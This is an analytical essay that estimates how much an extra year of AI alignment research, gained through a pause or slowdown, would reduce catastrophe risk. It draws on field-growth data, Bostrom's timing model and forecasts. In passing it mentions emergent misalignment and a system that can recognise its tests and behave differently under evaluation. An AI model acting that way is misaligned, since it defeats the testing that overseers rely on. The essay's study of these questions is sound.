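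Linch is right that the numbers don't cancel. The delay needed to break even depends only on the size of the alignment field, but the size of the capabilities field affects how hard that delay is to achieve. If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, persuading one of them to stop for a year delays AI by about 18 minutes, so it would take 100 of them to reach 29 hours. Max Clarke, also in the discussion, guessed that only about 3,000 people push the frontier forward, in which case ten would be enough. Both figures are guesses, and companies would replace some of the people who left. Persuading individuals looks like a slow way to delay AI. A rule that binds a whole company or country can slow thousands of people at once, so the argument for delay works best for such rules.

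The calculation also assumes that people who try to delay AI succeed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Larsen and colleagues that many such attempts speed AI up instead. People who hear how powerful AI will become may want to help build it to have a say in how it is used. He thought talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped those companies move faster. He considered some ways of buying time among the best things he himself could do, but the thought of a community of 10,000 people attempting it terrified him.

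Even a moderate risk of backfiring greatly increases the delay a person would have to aim for. If an attempt has a 60% chance of delaying AI and a 40% chance of hastening it by the same amount, on average it achieves only a fifth of the intended delay. In a field of 300, a person would then have to aim for a delay of about six days.

Clarke added that a clumsy attempt can make AI researchers less willing to cooperate with later ones, while a failed research project does no harm. Another reader objected that alignment research can backfire too, and cited OpenAI as the obvious example. Jan Kulveit thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the most ambitious attempts.

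In their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, Larsen and colleagues agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and thought that some of the most important work needed few people. One or two very good teams could probably run all the events needed to bring AI companies and safety researchers together, while five or more teams could usefully demonstrate failures in AI models. These limits make it less likely that half the field could clear the bar, even if the first few dozen people could.

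### How many person-years does a year add?

Growth makes the extra year worth slightly more than one person-year for each present researcher. Suppose the field has N people and its headcount has always grown at a rate r per year. Its cumulative effort so far is

N / ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Over the next year the headcount rises steadily from N to N × (1 + r), and the field adds

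r × N / ln(1 + r)

One more year therefore raises cumulative effort by the fraction r. This holds for any N, so an undercount doesn't change the result if the uncounted share of the field has stayed constant.

McAleese's figure of 604 full-time equivalents and his fitted growth rate of 21% a year imply that the field has done about 3,170 person-years of work and would do about 665 in the next year. That is only 61 more than if the headcount stayed at 604, because newcomers arrive gradually and most work for only part of the year. The table shows the person-years added during longer delays, starting from 604 people.

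| Length of delay | Grows 21% a year | Grows 10.5% a year | Stays the same | Shrinks 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 665 | 635 | 604 | 573 |
| 2 years | 1,470 | 1,340 | 1,210 | 1,090 |
| 5 years | 5,050 | 3,920 | 3,020 | 2,350 |
| 10 years | 18,150 | 10,370 | 6,040 | 3,730 |

Whether the field grows or shrinks has little effect on how much work it does over one year, but over ten years the most favourable case gives nearly five times as much work as the least favourable.

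The estimate of 3,170 person-years is probably too high, because the field was smaller in its early years than steady growth of 21% implies. Interpolating between estimates made at the time gives about 2,100 person-years for 2015 to 2025, and one more year would then add nearly a third to the total. Some of the early estimates used narrower definitions than McAleese's, so the true increase is probably between a fifth and a third.

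When a delay happens can matter more than how much the field grows during it. Suppose AI would arrive in five years and the field grows by 21% a year until then. A one-year delay could come now or just before AI arrives.

| | Delay now | Delay just before AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Field keeps growing during the delay | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| Field grows only while AI advances | 604 | 1,570 |

If AI is five years away, a one-year delay gives the field a sixth year of work. If the field grows steadily with time, it will be much larger by that sixth year, and the timing of the delay makes no difference. If the field grows only while AI advances, a delay now adds a year of work at the present headcount and postpones all later growth by a year. The extra work is then little more than a third of what it would be with steady growth. Anyone considering a pause this year therefore needs to know what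 makes the field grow.

A delay now can also use up the chance of one later. *Slowing AI*, a series of posts, argues that if a leading company uses up its lead by slowing down now, it can't use that lead to slow down just before it builds something dangerous.

### Does the field grow with time or with AI progress?

A field can grow through its own efforts, as researchers train newcomers and good results attract funding. It can also grow because AI improves and more people become worried or curious. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models both extremes. In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. In the second, earlier attention and work drive nearly all growth, so a field that has done 1% more work stays 1% ahead. Cotton-Barratt called the second model's assumption probably unrealistic and expected the truth to lie between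 the two.

The founding dates of organizations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* offer some evidence. They are better evidence than its headcounts, which McAleese projected back from current staff sizes.

| Years | New technical organisations | New non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | 3 | 6 |
| 2019–2020 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021–2022 | 23 | 6 |
| 2023–2024 | 25 | 18 |

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the first language model that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a short description. It released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The number of technical organisations jumped between the two releases, before most of the public had any experience of a capable language model. The number of non-technical organisations jumped only after ChatGPT.

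This pattern suggests that technical growth followed advances that specialists had noticed, while public attention mainly brought in people working on policy and advocacy. It doesn't fit a field that grows at the same rate regardless of AI progress. But new funding became available at about the same time. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and may explain some of that year's 14 new technical organisations, though not the nine from 2021. Ten more opened in 2023, after FTX collapsed, so the field could keep founding organisations through a severe funding shock while AI was advancing quickly. The field hasn't yet had a period of plentiful funding without AI progress.

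The list is also biased towards recent years, because it includes only three organisations that have closed. An organisation that opened in 2018 and failed in 2021 could easily be missing. This bias may explain part of the rise from 3 to 23, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that a pause would damage alignment research itself. It describes alignment as a cycle in which researchers observe a model's behaviour, correct it and check the result. Belrose argued that a pause would break this cycle by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She treats the years before GPT-3 as the last "pause" and expected another to bring another "winter". In those years, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and spent their time on theory and toy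 experiments that she thinks contributed little and sometimes misled people.

The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a pause today. AI was still advancing, and the alignment field had only a few dozen people, so its modest results may be due more to its small size than to a lack of models. Researchers in a pause would also keep their existing models. Emergent misalignment was first shown in GPT-4o, a GPT-4-generation model, almost two years after GPT-4 came out. There was evidently still something to learn from models of that level, though a ten-year pause might exhaust them. A critic in the discussion of Belrose's essay also found it suspect to claim that alignment research needs ever larger models.

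Belrose also points out that most proposals for a pause don't cover the development of new chips, whose performance for a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. She calculated that after a ten-year pause, AI systems would run at least 16 times as fast because of better hardware alone. At the same rate, hardware would improve by a factor of about 1.3 during a one-year pause. Developers would then make up some of the lost time, so the pause would give researchers less than a full extra year.

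### What happens to interest when a technology stalls?

AI stalled in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, when funders cut their support after it failed to meet expectations. These periods are now called AI winters. If a delay looked like another disappointment, people might stop worrying about powerful AI and take other jobs. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that if many years pass without the changes people predicted, the public may see ideas about AI risk as discredited.

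A stall caused by caution may have a different effect. Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives examples of moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. Biologists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year, and genetic engineering then grew enormously. This is some evidence that a short, deliberate halt doesn't have to drive researchers away. The comparison is loose, though, because those biologists were waiting to resume their own experiments, whereas alignment researchers would be working throughout.

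The field's growth during a delay may depend more on how near dangerous AI seems than on whether AI is still advancing. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), McAleese expected the number of alignment researchers to keep rising as more people recognised the problem and a solution came to seem more urgent. If governments halted development one step before a system they considered dangerous, the problem would still seem urgent a year later. Urgency would fade more easily if a gradual slowdown pushed the same system from five years away to fifteen.

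The field's growth is also likely to slow during a long delay. *What caused EA movement growth to slow down?* examines effective altruism, which supplied much of the alignment field's early funding and staff. If the movement had begun with 100 to 200 people in 2009 and doubled every year, it would have had between 100,000 and 200,000 by 2019. Its largest Facebook group had about 16,500 members, which the post used as a rough upper limit. The movement had still grown quickly, but extrapolating its early doubling would have overestimated its size by a factor of six to twelve.

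The 18,150 person-years in the table above depend on the same sort of extrapolation, which has the field growing from 604 people to about 4,000 in ten years. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note on how to plan for different arrival dates, estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. It says this growth could plausibly continue for another 10 to 20 years, but lists the risks that the movement fades, changes its values or loses its resources. It also predicts that governments and other donors will put more into the problem if they have longer to notice it. That growth would come from outside the field, and would continue during a delay only if people remained concerned.

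A delay could also reduce the field's funding. A strict pause would probably lower the value of AI companies, and so reduce the donations expected from their shares. If the companies' income fell, they might cut their safety teams along with other spending. Over one year this would have little effect, because most organisations already have grants to spend, but over five years the effect could be large.

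### When public alarm causes the delay

One event could both cause a delay and make the field grow. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how the mood among researchers darkened after a string of incidents, above all a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its writer came to think a pause or slowdown fairly likely. If a delay began this way, more people would already be worried about AI, and some of them would want to work on alignment.

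Alarm has already brought in government money and staff. In McAleese's list, the UK's AI Security Institute has 50 of the 136 technical staff at organisations that opened in 2023. The non-technical organisations that opened in 2023 and 2024 include the European AI Office and the US government's centre for AI standards.

However, faster recruitment would add little research during the year itself. If alarm doubled the growth rate from 21% to 42%, the field would do about 723 person-years of work instead of 665. The newcomers would also need mentors, who take years to train. Most of the benefit would come in later years, if powerful AI had not arrived by then.

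Moving experienced people from capabilities research would have a faster effect. If a company halted its capabilities work and moved 300 researchers to alignment on the first day of a one-year pause, they would add 300 person-years, about five times what ordinary growth adds. They would know little about alignment but would already know how to train models and run large experiments. The terms of a pause may therefore affect the amount of alignment research more than public opinion does.

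Some ways of buying time also recruit researchers. Larsen and colleagues expected clear demonstrations of AI misbehaving, and conversations with the people building AI, to bring more of those people into alignment research. But if Habryka is right that people want influence over AI development, the same demonstrations could bring more of them into capabilities research, so the field's share of talent could rise or fall.

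### Early work that pays off later

Training mentors, starting organisations and spreading useful ideas produce little research at first and more later, so they gain more from extra time than most experiments do. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) concluded that people should do more of this work early and leave most research on specific risks until later. A researcher who starts decades ahead may choose the wrong problem, or solve one that better tools would later make easy. He thought research done so early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much. An hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later.

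Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead. If a field grows by 21% a year entirely through its own efforts, each person leads to a hundred people after about 24 years, which fits his estimate well, but to only 2.6 after five years. The table shows the total work that would result from recruiting one fully trained researcher today, under the same generous assumption.

| Years until powerful AI | Recruit's own work | Total, including later recruits |
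|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 person-years | 2.4 person-years |
| 5 | 5 person-years | 8.4 person-years |
| 6 | 6 person-years | 11.2 person-years |
| 10 | 10 person-years | 30 person-years |

Having six years left instead of five adds 2.8 person-years, although the recruit works only one year longer. The true gain is smaller, since outside events cause some of the field's growth and a new recruit can't train others straight away. With two years left, growth adds so little that experienced people would usually do better to continue their research.

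Cotton-Barratt's two models led to opposite advice. He compared work useful if AI arrived within 20 years, by 2035, with work useful if it arrived in the 50 years after that. Colleagues at the institute supplied rough inputs, and their median answers implied that the later period was four to five times as likely. In the model without growth effects, work on early AI was still about three times as valuable, because fewer people would ever have the chance to do it. In the model driven entirely by growth, work on later AI was about one and a half times as valuable. For anyone who now thinks AI before 2035 is more likely than his colleagues did in 2015, both models would favor direct research more than these results suggest.

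In Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), he allowed for a movement that eventually stops growing. Recruiting people early brings forward its whole later growth, so the benefit is

(eventual size − current size) × time gained

In his example, a movement of 10,000 people grows by 10 a day towards a final size of 100,000. Ten extra recruits put its growth one day ahead, which adds 90,000 days of work in total, or about 25 years for each recruit. With a final size of 20,000, each recruit adds 2.5 years. If the alignment field now has 900 people, adds about 230 a year and will level off at 3,000, each extra recruit adds about nine years. Most of that work would come too late if powerful AI arrived within five years.

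Cotton-Barratt also warned against growing in ways that make enemies. In another of his examples, a controversial campaign brings in 300 people at once but permanently reduces the number who will ever be willing to join by 1%. For a movement of 10,000 heading for a million, the campaign eventually destroys more than twice as much work as it creates. If a field has only a few years left, most of that loss would come too late to matter, so it has more reason to recruit quickly and less reason to protect its reputation. A long delay reverses these incentives, but campaigners who win one by making AI researchers hostile could reduce the number of people willing to join the field.

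In a 2017 foreword, he added that large movements spend more effort on coordination, so doubling a movement's size might add substantially less than double the value. He thought the ideal community for some problems might be quite small.

Research can also help a field grow. In a reply to Ord's 2014 essay, one reader argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract others who want to talk. Emrik made a similar point about ideas. If a new method is hard to learn but helps everyone who uses it, a few people learn it first, their results persuade others to try it, and it may eventually spread through the whole field. An extra year helps most with methods that are still spreading, because they gain new users as well as another year of work.

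Twelve years after Ord's essay, a few readers returned to it to judge whether the field had followed the right course. One thought the field should have put more effort into growth and less into research, though he hesitated to criticise what had been a marked success. The two are hard to compare because early research drew many of today's mentors into the field.

Ord still wants some people to work on projects that take years. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, with a median date of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He wrote that founding a research field, finishing a PhD and training students would usually be less valuable than quicker projects if only the next three years counted, but could have very large effects if AI came later. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, he again rejected blanket advice to work only on things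 that produce results soon.

The value of an extra year for this kind of work also depends on whether people know it is coming. If governments announced a twelve-month pause in advance, MATS could add a cohort and an organisation could hire a junior researcher it had time to train. If they instead extended a three-month pause three times, the pause would also last a year, but for most of it nobody could count on having more than a few weeks left, so people would stick to projects they could finish quickly.

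## How much would an extra year of research reduce the risk?

An extra year would add roughly 600 to 1,000 person-years of alignment research. How much that lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on how much progress the work brings and how much that progress reduces the risk. Nobody has measured either relationship for alignment. Published estimates of the reduction are calculated from guesses, and they range from less than one percentage point a year to more than twenty.

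### From effort to progress

Researchers usually find the easy results first. One common way to describe this is to let progress follow the logarithm of cumulative effort, so that each doubling of all past work brings the same amount of progress. Going from 100 person-years to 200 then counts for as much as going from 3,170 to 6,340. The progress made in a year is

ln(cumulative effort at the end / cumulative effort at the start)

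*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports 604 technical staff, growing by 21% a year, which implies about 3,170 person-years of past work. If that growth continues, each year multiplies the total by 1.21 and adds ln 1.21, or 0.19, units of progress. If the field stops growing, it still adds 604 person-years a year, but to a larger total each time, so each year brings less progress than the one before.

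| Extra year | Field grows 21% a year | Field stays at 604 people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Fifth | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Tenth | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A hiring freeze reduces progress only slightly in a one-year delay, but over ten years the growing field makes 1.9 units of progress, compared with 1.1 for the frozen one. If the field has done only 2,100 person-years of work so far, as the older headcounts suggest, a growing field makes 0.28 units of progress in the first extra year instead of 0.19.

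In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones modeled duplicated effort in other kinds of research. In his model, a year's discoveries depend on the number of researchers raised to a power below 1. If the power is one half, twice as many researchers make only 1.4 times as many discoveries, because some of them work on the same ideas. Extra time largely avoids this loss, since people can read the first year's results before they plan the second year's work. If alignment researchers often duplicate each other's work, a year of delay is worth more than the same number of person-years from new recruits.

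Jones later worked with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the best-known study of diminishing returns in research. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The team also found that research productivity fell in farming and medicine, and that across the American economy it halved about every 13 years.

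The chip industry fits the logarithmic rule fairly well, because research effort that grew by a constant percentage brought steady progress. This is some support for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show how steep the curve is for alignment, a much younger field without anything as easy to count as transistors.

The rule also limits what AI labour can add. Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022 that AI assistants might make a late year of research five to ten times as valuable. At the lower end, the extra year would add the equivalent of about 3,300 person-years instead of 665. Progress would rise from 0.19 to 0.72 units, a little less than fourfold.

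### From progress to risk

The simplest assumption is that each year of research reduces the risk by the same number of percentage points. McAleese made this assumption in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* He first estimated the risk of catastrophe if somebody created superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in 2022. He thought the risk might be 90% or more without any alignment research. Toby Ord had put the risk from AI over the whole century at 10%, assuming that people would work hard to reduce it. McAleese chose 50%, between the two.

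He then guessed that researchers would need about 50 years to solve alignment, so each year of research would reduce the risk by one point. He thought an answer within a factor of ten was good enough, because he wanted to compare AI with other dangers that differ from one another by much more than that.

A reviewer doubted the straight line in McAleese's graph, arguing that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% should be much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, which means removing half of what remains. If each year's research instead removes a constant share of the remaining risk, and the first cut takes one year, the second takes 34 years. McAleese replied that he had expected the growing number of researchers, and the growing relevance of their work, to cancel out diminishing returns. He accepted that he might have underestimated diminishing returns, and added an exponentially falling curve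 to his graph.

The reviewer acknowledged that risk might fall in a straight line if the number of researchers grows exponentially. Under the logarithmic rule, this happens only if each unit of progress removes a fixed number of percentage points. If each unit instead removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, the curve flattens even with exponential growth. The two versions give almost the same result for a single year starting from 50%, so the choice between them matters mainly for long delays.

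*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that 10 to 20% of the work is done, which leads to a different model, in which a fixed amount of work remains. The post puts the work so far at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a central figure of 10,000. The central figure is about three times what McAleese's headcounts imply, partly because it includes people who spend only part of their time on safety. The range is wide because it combines several differing estimates by AI models.

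The time needed to finish doesn't depend on that total. If cumulative effort grows by 21% a year, getting from 20% to 100% takes 8 years, and getting from 10% to 100% takes 12. At twice that growth rate, it takes 5 to 7 years. The post assumes that powerful AI is 5 to 20 years away.

In this model, each year of research becomes more valuable as the field grows. The next year would complete 2 to 4% of the total work, and the final year would complete 17%. The post doesn't convert this progress into a reduction in risk, but if the risk is 50% now and falls in proportion to the work remaining, the next year would reduce it by 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

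The post estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Most of that work was inspection, testing and writing safety codes, and all of it helped a little. Alignment might instead resemble P versus NP, an unsolved mathematics problem, where a solution may need a new idea that few people are looking for. In that case, much of the field's past work may not count towards a solution, and an extra year would help only if it let somebody find and develop the idea. Soares's model of serial research implies a similar all-or-nothing result.

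### Forecasts of risk by date

A more direct approach is to ask people how dangerous AI would be if it arrived at different times. *Forecasting thread* (Lifland, 2022) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, given different arrival dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The thread did not define AGI exactly. About 40 people answered each question.

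| AGI arrives | Lifland's estimate | Median of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 87% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 75% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 65% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 46% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 34% |

Dividing the differences in risk between periods by the time between their midpoints gives a rough yearly reduction. In Lifland's estimates, the risk falls by 5 points over the 7.5 years from mid-2027 to 2035, or about 0.7 points a year. It then falls by another 5 points over 15 years, or about 0.3 points a year. The medians fall faster, by roughly 1 to 1.3 points a year over the same periods. The range is partly due to two people who seem to have answered twice.

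Individual answers varied widely around the medians. For 2025 to 2030, they ranged from 3% to 99%. Two people thought AI would be clearly more dangerous if it came later.

Lifland gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave another 20% to success mainly through hard technical work, where he thought extra time would help most, and 20% to success through technical work combined with a coordinated slowdown. In that last case, he guessed that a later date would help slightly, since AI would probably come after more warning signs, but he wasn't sure, because the leading developers might by then be less concerned about alignment.

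These forecasts are a poor measure of what a deliberate delay would do. If AGI arrives in 2050 because it was hard to build, it will probably also improve more gradually, which would make it safer even if alignment research achieved nothing. Part of the 0.7 points may therefore not come from research. But the estimates spread the benefit evenly over each period, so they could greatly understate the value of a year gained just before AGI arrives. Everyone also answered before ChatGPT came out, when few of them had seen a capable language model.

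Estimates of the risk can change a lot for reasons other than research. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes a personal estimate that has at least halved, mostly in the last five years or so. It attributes the fall to real advances in alignment, but also to the luck that companies built language models, which learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text. This removed some problems that researchers had expected to face.

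### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long a developer should wait for research to make superintelligence safer. He counts only the interests of people now alive. About 62 million of them die each year, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths. He compares waiting to postponing risky surgery for a fatal illness in the hope that the surgeons improve.

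In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, which means a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everybody. Safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as research lowers the danger of the launch by more than enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. This leads to a simple rule. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and k the rate at which research reduces the risk, developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

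(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research removes a share s of the risk each year, k is −ln(1 − s). At 10% a year, k is about 0.105, so developers should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. The table shows this threshold for several rates of progress, along with the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Share of risk removed per year | Launch when risk falls to | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% | Best delay from 80% |
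|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour short delays. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, a developer facing a 50% risk cuts it by half a percentage point by waiting a year, while one person in 40 dies. If research removes 90% a year, most of the risk is gone within a year or two, and waiting longer gains little. The longest delays are favoured when research is slow enough to need many years but fast enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh the deaths.

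Bostrom also tried versions in which people care less about the distant future, have better lives after the launch, or avoid gambles. With 10% progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay was 9.4 years before these changes. When he used a 3% discount rate and doubled the quality of life after the launch, the best delay ranged from 6.7 to 11.3 years.

### A year before AGI and a year after

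Research is unlikely to reduce risk at a constant rate, and the rate varies in Bostrom's more detailed model. Before AGI exists, research removes 5 or 10% of the risk each year. Once developers have a system they could deploy, researchers can study it and use it to help with their work. Research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year. The rate drops to 5 or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that.

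Using the lower rates and a risk of 50% at the start, a year's research has the following effect depending on when it happens.

| When the year comes | Share of risk removed | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5% | 2.5 points |
| First year with a deployable system | 43% | 21.5 points |
| Second year | 12% | 3.3 points |
| Third year | 5% | 1.3 points |

The first 3.6 months with the new system account for about 15 of the 21.5 points. This is why Bostrom favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is even to speed up AI development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

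He presents these rates as plausible assumptions, without measurements to support them. Researchers would plausibly learn a lot from the actual system, but a 70% rate requires them to find the dangerous flaws quickly and know how to fix them. If the system can recognise its tests, or if the worst failures appear only when it runs on a large scale, they could make much less progress in those months. Since the model assumes this burst of progress to reach its conclusion, it can't be evidence that the burst will happen.

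Waiting also gives developers a chance to test a system before they decide whether to launch it. Bostrom modelled this by supposing that nobody knows the starting risk, and that each 20% cut in the risk brings a new pass-or-fail test. Developers in the model launched earlier if the system passed and later if it failed. The tests improved the outcome in all eight scenarios, but by no more than 3.6% on his measure of welfare. He expects real tests to be worth more, because they can also show researchers what to work on next. Tests would be worth nothing if a developer had already decided to launch.

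### Whose interests count

Bostrom's basic model counts only living people, a choice that has a large effect on how long to wait. At a risk of 50%, the model makes a one-year delay worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. This threshold rises to 1.9 points at a risk of 20%, because more of the people who die while waiting would otherwise have lived to benefit, and falls to 0.4 points at a risk of 80%.

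McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is slightly below the model's threshold at 50% risk, and Lifland's 0.7 is below the threshold of about 0.9 at 60% risk. The medians from Lifland's thread meet the threshold. None of these published guesses is precise enough to settle whether waiting a year is good for people alive today.

Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives will accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. McAleese compared AI with other dangers using Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new threats, which total about 8% a century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly. If the risk from AI is 50%, only half of this counts against waiting, because AI that goes wrong can't protect anyone from the other threats. A year's delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by only 0.04 points, and even Lifland's smallest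 figure is several times that.

Readers of Bostrom's paper objected strongly to its leaving out future people. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out as a result. Another noted that most people want their children to have good lives and the world not to end, and that counting healthy years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view as a complete moral position, but thought it worth examining as one part of a larger one. His paper leaves future generations for later work.

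### What gets worse during a delay

The yearly risk from other sources may be higher than Ord's average suggests. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that the years just before superintelligence could be unusually dangerous, because AI may already help people make biological weapons and great powers may be tempted to fight over who gets ahead. If the whole 8% fell within the next 20 years, the risk would average 0.4 percentage points a year. That is no longer negligible, but it is still less than most estimates of how much a year of alignment research would reduce the risk from AI.

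Careless developers may be a bigger problem. Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 30% risk of catastrophe and a careless one with a 60% risk, and that the careless company has a 20% chance of getting there first. The overall risk is 36%. If a one-year delay lets researchers cut both companies' risks by 3 percentage points but also raises the careless company's chance of getting there first to 30%, the overall risk is still 36%, because the two effects cancel out.

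How likely this is depends on who pauses. If only the leading company pauses, the others keep moving, and Bostrom thinks its lead is currently no more than a few months. A pause that binds every developer avoids this until somebody cheats or moves the work to a military programme. McAleese also worried that cheaper computing would let small groups build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team.

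Forethought also estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, the note's two estimates are 0.21 and 0.044 if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027. They rise to 0.27 and 0.068 for 2035, then fall to 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045. A later date gives institutions more time to prepare and makes it less likely that a handful of people seize power. But it also makes it more likely that China or another authoritarian government shapes the outcome, and leaves people worried about safety with less influence over the leading developers. The people who made these estimates said they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

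Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to support a second one when they need it. Hasty rules can create paperwork that takes researchers' time without making any system safer. A temporary ban might also become permanent, which would be a serious loss if AI could have cured diseases.

McAleese's and Bostrom's models also assume, in effect, that developers use whatever researchers find. If a year's findings could reduce risk by 5 percentage points, but developers adopt only a fifth of them and that fifth is about as useful as the rest, the year reduces risk by about one point.

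### Three sets of assumptions

The table below gives rough estimates, starting from a 50% risk in every case. It uses the logarithmic rule, under which each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. At 21% annual growth, a doubling takes 3.6 years. If the risk falls each year in the same proportion as in McAleese's first step, from 50% to 49%, a doubling removes 7% of it. Bostrom's rates of 5% and 10% a year remove 17% and 32%.

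The other inputs are judgements. The adoption rates range from 20%, which Larsen and colleagues guessed in 2022, to 80%. The lowest estimate of the risk added by delay is about what Ord's figures imply for other dangers, and the higher estimates allow for careless developers catching up.

| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 604 | 604 | 900 |
| Growth during the year | none | 21% | 26% |
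| Person-years added | 604 | 665 | 1,010 |
| Share of risk removed by doubling past effort | 7% | 17% | 32% |
| Fall in risk if developers use every finding | 0.9 points | 2.5 points | 6.0 points |
| Share of that fall achieved in practice | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Risk added by the delay | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Net change in risk | up 0.8 points | down 0.8 points | down 4.7 points |

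The number of person-years has little effect on the result. If the cautious case assumes the hopeful case's larger and faster-growing field, the possible fall in risk increases from 0.9 to 1.2 points, but the extra year still raises risk overall. If it instead assumes the hopeful case's adoption rate and harm from delay, the net effect changes from a 0.8-point rise in risk to a 0.6-point fall, with the same amount of research.

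Timing could matter even more. If the extra year in the middle case came just after developers had a deployable system, and Bostrom's rates for that period were right, the net reduction in risk would be about 10 points instead of 0.8.
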